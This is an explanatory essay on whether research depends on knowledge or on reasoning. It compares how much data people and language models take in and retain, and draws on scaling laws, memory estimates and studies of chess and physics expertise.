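# How much knowledge research takes: human experts, language models, and reasoning versus memorisation

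## The argument that research needs little knowledge, and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it, and it trains on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. People who do original research have read a tiny fraction of that amount and remember even less. Since about 2023, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that research cannot depend mainly on knowledge, because people do it with so little. They conclude that a model that knows nearly everything yet discovers nothing must lack reasoning. Whether this follows depends on how much people and models actually take in and retain, what counts as reasoning, and what models have discovered since.

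The best-known form of the argument is a question that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. Patel said that models had memorised practically all of human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. The question reached a wider audience in February 2025 through *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which included Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. Patel added a historical example on the podcast that April, saying that someone had noticed that a lack of magnesium affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine, and that magnesium supplements then helped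 many sufferers.

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Human researchers learn from little data and remember little.
2. Language models learn from vastly more data and hold vastly more.
3. Models nevertheless fall short of researchers.
4. So what models lack is reasoning, not knowledge.

Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) makes a rough comparison of how much language people and AI models learn from. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million tokens by adulthood (a token is the unit of text a model processes and generates, on average a little less than a word). The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

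In early 2025 hardly anyone disputed that models fell short at research. Wolf observed in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025) that models had all of humanity's knowledge in memory but had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) looked for a new conceptual discovery by a language model and found none. It guessed that the first would come in pure mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, and doubted that any indisputable case would arrive soon. The software engineer Sean Goedecke treated "the lack of mathematical progress" as one of the facts that needed explaining. This claim is now out of date in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI released full or partial solutions that October to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model.

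How much that matters depends on the standard one sets. Wolf expected that a model would soon find a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians had, and said in advance that this would not satisfy him. He complained that models answer questions but do not ask them, and compared them to himself, an excellent student who became a mediocre researcher.

The last step was open to doubt even while the third stood, because it works by elimination and so depends on having listed every plausible explanation. Two more came up in the April 2025 conversation. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people cannot do what Patel asked either. English speakers know "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly any of them notice the common root until they see it in a dictionary. Connections are easy to check but hard to find, because a million facts make about 500 billion possible pairs. Patel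 answered that people do sometimes find such connections, and Alexander attributed those successes more to good heuristics and years of thought than to having everything in memory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, offered the simpler explanation that nobody had trained the models to look for connections.

The essayist Gwern proposed another explanation in *LLM Daydreaming*, which was in circulation by July 2025. Models stop learning once their training ends, and they have no equivalent of the idle background thought from which people's sudden ideas seem to come. As a remedy, Gwern suggested that one program draw random pairs of concepts and look for a link, and that a second program throw out the dull results. Nearly all the pairs would be useless, so the method would be expensive. Amodei admitted in 2023 that he had no real answer, but thought the models' skill was a little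 below what discovery takes. He also suggested that the need for knowledge varies by field, since biology requires knowing a lot, while in physics one has to "think and come up with a formula".

### How a language model learns

A language model is a very long calculation containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a vast collection of text through the calculation. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A standard procedure then adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process is repeated trillions of times, and nothing in it dictates what the parameters should store. Predicting the word after "The capital of Peru is" requires a fact, but for "17 + 25 =" and every other sum like it,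 a method takes up less room than a table of answers.

Most current models then go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, taking anywhere from a few steps to hundreds of thousands. A grader scores the final answer, and training uses that score to adjust the parameters towards or away from every step that led there. Patel points out in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that this works only if the model already has some chance of reaching a correct solution, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce. In one common version, the model tries each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

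A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can still learn a new task from instructions and examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but this does not change the parameters, so the model loses what it learned once that text is removed.

### Memorising, knowing and reasoning

A pupil who has seen the equation x² + 6x = 16 before and recalls that the answers are 2 and −8 is relying on memorisation, which means storing particular examples or answers in order to reproduce them. That no real number has a negative square is factual knowledge, like a date or a melting point. Completing the square is procedural knowledge, which means a stored method. The pupil halves the 6, squares the result and adds the 9 to both sides, which turns the equation into (x + 3)² = 25 and gives both answers.

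Suppose the same pupil is then given x⁴ + 6x² = 16, and nothing like it has come up in class. The pupil may notice that this is the earlier equation with x² in place of x, so x² must be 2 or −8. Squares are not negative, so the pupil may then discard −8 and conclude that x is the positive or negative square root of 2. This is reasoning, which means using steps that also work on other unfamiliar problems to reach a conclusion that was not already stored.

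The example shows why the terms are hard to apply from outside. The reasoning needed a stored fact and a stored method. A pupil who had practised twenty such substitutions would write the same lines as a routine, so an observer cannot tell the two cases apart without knowing what the pupil had seen. The same difficulty arises with language models when test questions or their answers were in the training data, which is called contamination.

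### Three quantities in one comparison

"How much knowledge" can mean the data a learner has seen, the information it has kept, or the knowledge it uses on a given problem. These amounts can be very different. The pupil may have worked through several hundred exercises (data seen), remembered a few methods and rules (information kept), and needed one method and one rule for the equation above (knowledge used).

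A language model keeps only a small part of the information in its training text. In an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Patel calculated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for about 0.07 bits per token. He divided the size of the finished model by the length of its training text, so the figure measures the space available rather than the information stored. Karpathy called what remains a "hazy recollection" of the documents. Patel estimated that the model holds about 35 million times as much information about each token in its prompt as about each token of training text, and Karpathy compared the text in the prompt to working memory.

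The four-step argument switches between these quantities. When people say that a mathematician needed very little knowledge for a proof, they often mean the few facts that appear in it. When they say that a model has an enormous amount, they mean its training text. But a mathematician who proves a lemma from four facts has read more than four, and may have needed to know several hundred to pick those four. A model that solves the same problem may also use four. A fair comparison matches the data the mathematician has seen with the data the model has seen, and does the same for the other two quantities. It must also allow for priors, the things a learner assumes or is built to expect before it meets any data, which in people include whatever evolution supplied.

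### Two different conclusions

People who find the argument persuasive draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude that models cannot reason, or barely can, and that their knowledge hides this. Others conclude that the knowledge itself does harm, either by keeping the ability to reason from developing or by interfering with it when the model tries to solve a problem.

The idea that knowledge can substitute for a missing capacity owes much to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which François Chollet objected to judging machines by their skill at a task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning, and probably could have learned other things. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its makers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence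 as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking account of the learner's built-in knowledge (its "priors"), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. If two systems start with the same priors and get the same practice on tasks neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The part of this definition that concerns data is called sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

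In a 2024 interview (Metacast, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*), Chollet applied the idea to language models. He described them as a big memory that developers improve by cramming in as much knowledge and as many patterns as possible.

The definition gives the four-step argument only limited support, for two reasons. The first is that, in Chollet's account, skill gained from built-in knowledge or extensive training data masks a system's ability to generalise, but does not show that the ability is absent. A model trained on very broad data may generalise well or badly, and we cannot tell which from its scores on familiar tasks.

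The other lies in the formal version, which separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In Chollet's example of a game-playing network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is its product. On that reading, the trillions of tokens used to train language models count against the training procedure, but they don't settle what a trained model can do. In-context learning complicates this, because it makes the finished model a learner too, and often a quick one. Chollet did not offer his definition as the only true one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all of it. So one can accept that models learn very inefficiently and still hold that they reason well once trained.

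Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, came close to arguing that research needs little knowledge in the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old, he argued, has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes models make. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does very well after 100 hours, and one would expect the second to have the better career. He described models as a more extreme version of the first student. He agreed that evolution could explain people's head start in sight and movement, but not in mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone.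 This suggested to him that people have a better way of learning.

Sutskever offered this judgement in conversation, without measurements to support it, and declined to say what the better way might be. He was also speaking before the 2026 results in mathematics. Other experts have leaned the opposite way. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". The two views may conflict less than they seem to, since a learner can learn little from each token and still store a great deal in each parameter.

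Karpathy is the clearest advocate of the idea that knowledge does harm. He thinks pretraining has two unrelated effects, filling the model with knowledge and building the internal machinery for problem-solving and in-context learning. In the October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the knowledge is "probably holding back" the models, because they rely on it and do badly when a task departs from what is on the internet. He therefore proposed removing most of it and keeping a "cognitive core". His evidence came from nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that he had written in an unusual style. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that coding models kept misreading it because they had "too much memory" of the typical ways of doing things.

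Karpathy's complaint depends on models having the capacity to reason, since memory cannot get in the way of a capacity they lack. Anyone who thinks models cannot reason at all would have to make the weaker claim that knowledge stopped the capacity from forming.

### What would count as evidence

Given Chollet's distinction, slow learning alone would not show that models cannot reason. Better evidence would be failure on problems that look unfamiliar but need only facts and methods the model demonstrably has, especially if people with the same information succeed. Putting every necessary fact into the prompt would make the test cleaner. The strongest evidence that models can reason would be a correct solution to a problem nobody had solved, because there would be no stored answer to recall. It would still matter how the model got there, since a stored method may have happened to fit, or the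 system may have made an enormous number of attempts and used a checker to select the correct one. Success by a model that holds few facts would also count against a missing capacity, because the model would have little knowledge to compensate for one.

Testing the claim that knowledge does harm requires comparing models. Mistakes like those with nanochat show that memory sometimes misleads, but it may still help far more often. Two models of equal size and training would support the claim if the one that knew fewer facts did better on unfamiliar problems. The claim would be weaker if removing facts made reasoning worse, or if the same parameters turned out to be used for both facts and reasoning. Such an experiment would also help test the claim that models merely lack a capacity. If that claim is right and knowledge has been substituting for reasoning, a model that loses knowledge should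 get worse at hard problems, whereas it should improve if knowledge has been interfering.

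## Estimates of how much data people and models take in and how much they keep

A rough calculation gives a total close to Patel's figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in about 11.7 million words a year, or 210 million in 18 years. That is 210 million tokens if each word counts as one, or 280 million at the more usual rate of four tokens to three words. A talkative family or a habit of reading would raise the total, but probably not by a factor of ten.

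The figure for models is much less certain. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast calls the difference "close to a million fold", but his range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens supports that only at the upper end. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times what the person has seen, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and 200 trillion is a million times. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times. All of these gaps are enormous, but a gap of 50,000 would be much easier to explain by eyesight or brain size than a gap of a million.

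### What people keep

The psychologist Thomas Landauer published the best-known estimate of how much human memory holds in 1986. Earlier attempts had mostly counted parts of the brain and guessed how much each part could store. According to Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), Landauer instead treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future, and measured how much information people remembered.

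Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory would raise the score. Often a second group took the test without seeing the material, which showed how well people could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the groups into bits (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely) and divided by the time people had spent studying. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

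Merkle thinks the estimate is probably right only to within a factor of ten. It also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. When a critic challenged the work in 1988, Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities". That distinction matters in any comparison with models.

A more generous calculation, from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), gives an upper limit on how much a person could keep. They reviewed measurements of how fast people take in or act on information, from typing to memorising shuffled packs of cards, and found rates of around 10 bits per second. Someone who absorbed information at that rate day and night for 100 years and forgot nothing would end up with about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They estimate the brain's storage capacity at about 50 terabytes, assuming 100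 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) that hold about 5 bits each. So the brain seems to have room for some 10,000 times more than it ever has to store.

For a single body of knowledge, there is an estimate of what an adult English speaker knows about the language. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning. If a child could at first take a three-word sentence to have either of two structures, and an adult knows which is right, the adult has gained one bit. They added up such gains for five kinds of knowledge:

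| Kind of knowledge | Best guess (bits) | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 40,000 meanings, each placed on 300 dimensions at 1 bit per dimension |
| Frequency of words | 80,000 | 2 bits per word, enough to sort words into four levels |
| Syntax | 697 | the correct structure for 111 varied textbook sentences |

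The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Nearly all of it is word meanings. There is no accepted theory for calculating how much information these contain, so the 300 dimensions are an informed guess. The lower bound assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words. The estimate leaves out some things every speaker knows, such as which words tend to follow which.

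The estimate for syntax is the most relevant to research. The exact size is uncertain, but a person's knowledge of syntax takes up about as much space as the meanings of two or three words, and it applies to every sentence they hear. The number of bits someone has stored is therefore a poor guide to how much they can do with them.

### What models keep

To measure how much a model has stored, rather than how much it could store, an experimenter needs training data that contains an exactly known amount of information and that the model cannot infer from anything else.

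Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store by training them on facts about up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, nearly all picked at random, so a model could only learn them by storing them. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models held about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. After 100 exposures, they held about 1 bit per parameter. The models could learn to answer questions about the people as well as repeat the text, so they were doing more than copying. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

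In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger collections of random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Each model memorised the small collections completely, but beyond a certain collection size the total it memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra space went unused.

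These figures depend on the experiment. A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures how wide a model must be to memorise a given number of items perfectly, instead of giving a single figure. An estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter is close enough for comparisons with people, because the human estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten.

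### A worked comparison

A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, can hold 2 trillion bits (250 gigabytes) at 2 bits per parameter, or 3.6 trillion bits (450 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter. That is 2,000 to 3,600 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for a person, and 65 to 120 times the ceiling from Zheng and Meister. The model was trained on 75,000 times as much text as the person takes in, so by Landauer's estimate its lead in storage is 20 to 40 times smaller than its lead in intake. Even this overstates the model's lead in storage, because Landauer's figure is what people were found to remember, while the model's figure is the most it could store.

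By these estimates, a person keeps more per token than a model can. At Landauer's rate, an 18-year-old has retained about 750 million bits, or nearly 4 for each token of language heard or read, although the total includes memories of pictures and music. The model has room for 0.13 to 0.24 bits per token. Patel's figure of 0.07 for Llama 3 counts all 16 bits of every parameter, and it falls below 0.01 if only 2 bits per parameter are usable.

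A model may also hold much less useful knowledge than its capacity allows. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter with clean data and heavy repetition, neither of which is typical of real training. When they mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that had met each fact 100 times stored 20 times less of the useful material. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the loss to a factor of two. A result that appears in three specialist papers gets far fewer than 100 exposures, so a model may well have been trained on the finding a researcher needs without retaining it.

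A count of bits also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. A random birth date in the experiment takes about 16 bits to store, so about 43 birth dates take as many bits as the syntax of English does by Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate. The random strings filled the models' capacity but contained no patterns to learn. In a model trained on ordinary text, the parameters have to store grammar and methods for solving problems as well as facts.

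Facts and methods seem to use a model's capacity differently. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on about 1,300 facts that nobody could deduce, such as the year a particular museum opened or the field of an obscure computer scientist. Among 93 models of known size, the number of parameters accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. On tests of general ability, by contrast, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance has halved about every three and a half months. Li had dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which must have strengthened the link with size but would not explain why newer models failed to improve. If the finding holds, much of a model's size is used to store facts, and its skills could fit in far fewer parameters.

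Morris and colleagues also found that a very large amount of training data can make a model stop memorising. With real text, their small models first memorised individual passages. They began to predict unseen text better only when the collection exceeded their capacity, presumably because they could then improve only by using patterns shared between passages. When the collection was large enough and free of duplicates, the models could complete passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen. Models may still have memorised answers to famous problems, because these appear on the internet many times.

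### Whether evolution counts as earlier training

Evolution has shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so pretraining may only bring a model to the point where a newborn begins. Patel replies that the genome is too small for evolution to have done the equivalent of pretraining. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes.

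The genome actually holds less, about 750 megabytes. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. Storing each letter as a whole byte would take 3 gigabytes. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, or 17,000 for every bit of genome, so evolution cannot have set each synapse's strength individually. Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that experience determines the rest.

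But his reply only shows that people can't inherit an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge. The genome still has plenty of room for assumptions that make learning fast. At 750 megabytes, it is tiny next to a language model but six times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers from a whole life. Even the part that codes for proteins, at 7.5 to 15 megabytes, is several times the estimate for knowing English. Most of the genome has nothing to do with thinking, but a few well-chosen bits can save a learner a great deal of data. For example, the 697 bits of syntax pick out one possibility from about 10^210, and a child born with some of those bits would have that much less to learn.

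Patel's second reply doesn't depend on the genome. He argues that even if pretraining makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should then learn new skills with as little teaching as an educated adult needs. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have, while an adult doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up another programming language.

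### Whether the senses supply the missing data

Children also take in data by seeing, hearing and touching things. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at up to 100 million bits per second. At that rate, the nerve could carry nearly 4 × 10^16 bits over the waking hours of 18 years. A hundred trillion tokens of English hold about 4 × 10^14 bits, at one bit per character and four characters per token. By this count, the child has had up to a hundred times as much data as the model.

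Few people who have looked closely accept the raw count, because most of what the eye sends is predictable from what it sent a moment earlier. Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that an image contains only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens' worth of information. Patel himself allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for the senses by adulthood, and he understates how large a concession this is. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 100 trillion has taken in a thousand times as much, and one trained on 10 trillion only a hundred times as much.

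Zheng and Meister go much further and doubt that people learn more than a little through their senses. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to a world with few other orientations. Narrowing the range from all orientations to a few amounts to about 2 bits. That seems too low an estimate for learning to see, since it covers only the simplest statistics of a scene, and telling faces apart or judging whether a shelf will hold must take more. They concede that people might absorb a lot unconsciously but say that nobody has convincingly explained how.

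Blind and deaf people provide a more direct test. If people were intelligent because of the amount of sensory data they take in, losing the largest part of it should greatly reduce their intelligence. Patel says that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Gwern says much the same about blind and deaf people's fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Neither cites a study, although the broad claim fits common experience. It shows that no single sense is essential, but not that people could do without all of them, because a blind child still learns about objects by handling them and about space by moving through it.

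### Whether the brain is simply bigger

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, and if a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain has 20 times as many. Perhaps a model the size of a brain would need no more data than a person does.

One can estimate the saving from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard one in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

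L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to several hundred training runs. Adding parameters shrinks A/N^a but doesn't change B/D^b, the error due to limited data.

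To find how much data unlimited parameters would save, start with a model that makes the best use of its computing budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split, making the model 1% larger helps exactly as much as cutting the data by 1% hurts, which means that

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now give the model unlimited parameters, so that the parameter term disappears, and call the smaller amount of data that yields the same error D′:

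B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives a data saving of a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in that fit in 2024, and their corrected values of 0.35 and 0.37 give about 7. Patel says "~10". If the factor is 8.5, even an infinitely large model would gain no more from a person's 200 million tokens than a well-proportioned model gains from about 1.7 billion. Llama 3 was trained on almost 9,000 times the larger number.

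The saving is somewhat larger for the models companies now build. To keep running costs down, developers often make a model smaller than the formula recommends and train it on more data, so extra parameters would help it more. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the same calculation gives a saving of about 12 times with the original constants and 33 times with the corrected ones, both far below 75,000.

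The scaling law is weak evidence for Patel's conclusion that people must be on a different scaling curve, though the conclusion may be right. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. The law's constants come from models with up to about 16 billion parameters and at least 5 billion training tokens, but the calculation applies them to a parameter count thousands of times larger than the largest model's and a data set well below the smallest. The constants also describe one family of models trained in one way, and a different learning procedure could have different exponents.

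L, the law's measure of prediction error, has a deeper problem. Gwern points out that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at nearly everything else. People therefore don't do especially well on the law's own measure, and there may be no anomaly to explain. It is still puzzling that people get so much ability out of such mediocre prediction, and a formula for prediction error can't explain why.

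Gwern suspects that network size has an effect the law doesn't include. He proposes that a hugely oversized network, trained on a small and varied set of data with very large adjustments at each step, would memorise badly and perform poorly for a long time, then settle on solutions that generalise the way people's do. This would fit the brain's 10,000-fold surplus of storage, but it would be an exception to what Morris and colleagues saw, since their models with spare capacity memorised instead of generalising. Gwern rates his idea "unlikely". One could test it by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps.

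### How much of the gap comes from unequal comparisons

The gap may not have a single explanation. The opposing case is that it combines several unequal comparisons and has been mistaken for a fact about learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after 16 years of moving around in the world, whereas a network that starts from random parameters has to learn what a road is. The network must also run on a computer that fits in a car, so it is far smaller than a brain and needs more data to compensate. People are also much slower at a task when they can't use what they already know, as experiments with disguised video games have shown.

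A pretrained model can also learn quickly. It may pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a programming tool correctly after reading the instructions once. Gwern thinks the overall gap is real, but finds that neural networks learn about as well as people from small amounts of data when the comparison is narrow and fair, and thinks a good theory has to explain this.

Companies have also had little reason to use less data. Because text has been cheap and computing power expensive, they have preferred fresh text to the several existing methods for learning more from each page. People also seem to get extra practice by imagining what their actions would lead to, and the training of language models has no close equivalent. Given all this, the gap might come down to a few missing parts that researchers already know roughly how to build. Most of them would need more computation,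 so a model that learned from as little data as a person might be even more expensive to train than today's models.

On the driving example, Patel says that even if all of the teenager's 16 years count as practice, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. There is no agreed way to convert a childhood into miles of driving, so his estimate doesn't settle the matter.

A better reply avoids the conversion. Suppose an AI system spent the equivalent of 18 years in simulated worlds, playing games, watching videos and reading books, and then spent 30 hours driving a car. If any known general-purpose method could turn that experience into a competent driver, someone would surely have used it, since it would have been much easier than what the car companies did. Nobody has, so the brain apparently does something that current methods do not, even with the same amount of experience.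 Defenders of the opposing case can say that such a system would be too big for a car's computer, which is probably part of the reason. But they also grant that a few ideas are still missing, particularly for learning continuously from experience, so the two sides mainly disagree about how hard those ideas will be to find.

A chess program that trains by playing against itself may need only a handful of games against anyone else, but it still needs tens of millions of games in total to get good. No human could play that many, even in the imagination, so treating self-play as imagined practice is a weaker defence of the program's data efficiency than it looks.

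The claim that people learn from fewer examples than models holds up against the objections only for lasting learning. Models can learn quickly from a prompt, but they retain what they learn only if their parameters change, and that takes far more examples than a person needs. A researcher who spends a month on a problem learns quickly and retains what they learn, so in the fourth week they remember what went wrong in the first.

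## What studies of experts and the history of science show about how much researchers know

People store far less knowledge than a language model can, but that doesn't mean researchers could do their work with less knowledge than they have. Psychologists studying how much experts know started with chess, which looks like a test of pure reasoning because a beginner can learn the rules in an afternoon and the whole position is visible on the board.

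### Chess masters

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found hardly any differences between the way chess masters and weaker players think. Masters considered about as many moves and looked about as far ahead, but the moves they considered were better. They did stand out on a memory test. After looking at a position from a game for five seconds, they could put about 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back in the right places.

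Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then arranged the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions. In later experiments strong players have usually kept a small advantage on random boards, presumably because a few familiar arrangements turn up by chance.

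So the master's memory was not much better in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw familiar groups of pieces, such as a king sheltered behind a row of pawns, and remembered each group, or "chunk", as one item. People can keep only about five items in mind over a few seconds, but five chunks of four or five pieces include most of the pieces on a board.

The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. There are 12 kinds of chess piece and 64 squares, so it takes 9.6 bits to specify one piece on one square and about 43 bits to specify a chunk of four or five pieces. 50,000 chunks therefore take about 2 million bits, a sixth of what Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for knowing English. A model could store them in about a million parameters, which is very few for a language model, but a person takes years to learn them.

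The chunks are also not memories of particular games. In another test, with nine positions from master games, the master recognised four of the games within a second. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four positions and 79% in the other five.

Someone who understands a chess position for other reasons might also remember it better, so masters' good memory for positions doesn't prove that chunks make them play well. Some psychologists think that calculating ahead matters more than Chase and Simon allowed. A computer can also play very well without a master's ability to spot promising moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, most of which a master would not have considered. People need knowledge of patterns to narrow their search because they can examine so few positions.

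### Physicists

Physics is closer to research than chess is. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 problems from a mechanics textbook to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a one-semester course. They asked each participant to group the problems they would solve in similar ways, without solving them.

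Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and made nearly the same piles as before when asked to sort again. But the undergraduates mostly grouped problems that mentioned the same things, such as springs or blocks on slopes. The PhD students grouped problems that depended on the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. They also took 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates, so they were probably doing more than recognising a type at a glance.

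To check this interpretation, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two were identical except for the question at the end. (For a block on a slope, for example, conservation of energy is the easiest way to find the speed at the bottom, but finding the acceleration takes Newton's second law.) One novice sorted the problems entirely by appearance. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted them by law but split the piles again by object. A graduate student's piles differed from the intended laws on four problems, and a physics professor's on only one.

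Many psychologists concluded from work like this that experts differ from novices mainly in having an organised knowledge of their field. The undergraduates grouped things consistently, so they could find similarities, but they lacked the categories they needed to recognise which similarities mattered. Studies of medical diagnosis and school algebra supported the same conclusion. Some students could identify the type of algebra problem from an opening phrase like "a river steamer", which suggested a question about going upstream and downstream.

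The division between experts and novices is less sharp than the original study suggested. *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* repeated the exercise with three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each, and found that many beginners sorted as well as many graduate students. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* found that surface similarities also misled experts, though less often. Among novices who had taken the same courses, those who paid more attention to principles were better at solving problems, so something other than exposure to the material must explain why some had organised it better.

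General reasoning ability may help explain why some experts do better than others. Burgoyne and colleagues pooled studies of chess in 2016 and found a correlation of about 0.24 between skill and fluid reasoning, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was weaker among adults and ranked players, perhaps because most people who found the game hard had given up. The evidence is better for research itself. In 2008, Park, Lubinski and Benbow studied people who had scored in the top 1% on reasoning tests at about age 13. Among those who later earned the same level of degree, the ones with higher mathematics scores at 13 produced more patents and scientific papers. Thirteen-year-olds know hardly any research mathematics, so the scores can't have measured expert knowledge.

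These findings are compatible. Someone who reasons well probably builds up organised knowledge faster and gets more out of it, but the findings rule out the idea that a good enough reasoner can do without that knowledge.

### The same claim about machines

Researchers in artificial intelligence had reached a similar view by the 1980s. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) called it the Knowledge Principle, the idea that a system performs a complex task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it can apply to it. Their main example was Dendral, a program begun in the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In one problem, geometry alone allowed almost 43 million structures for a molecule with 20 carbon atoms. Rules for how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 15 million, and further chemistry and rules of thumb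 for one kind of measurement cut it to about 1.1 million. Adding rules for interpreting a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, left only one structure.

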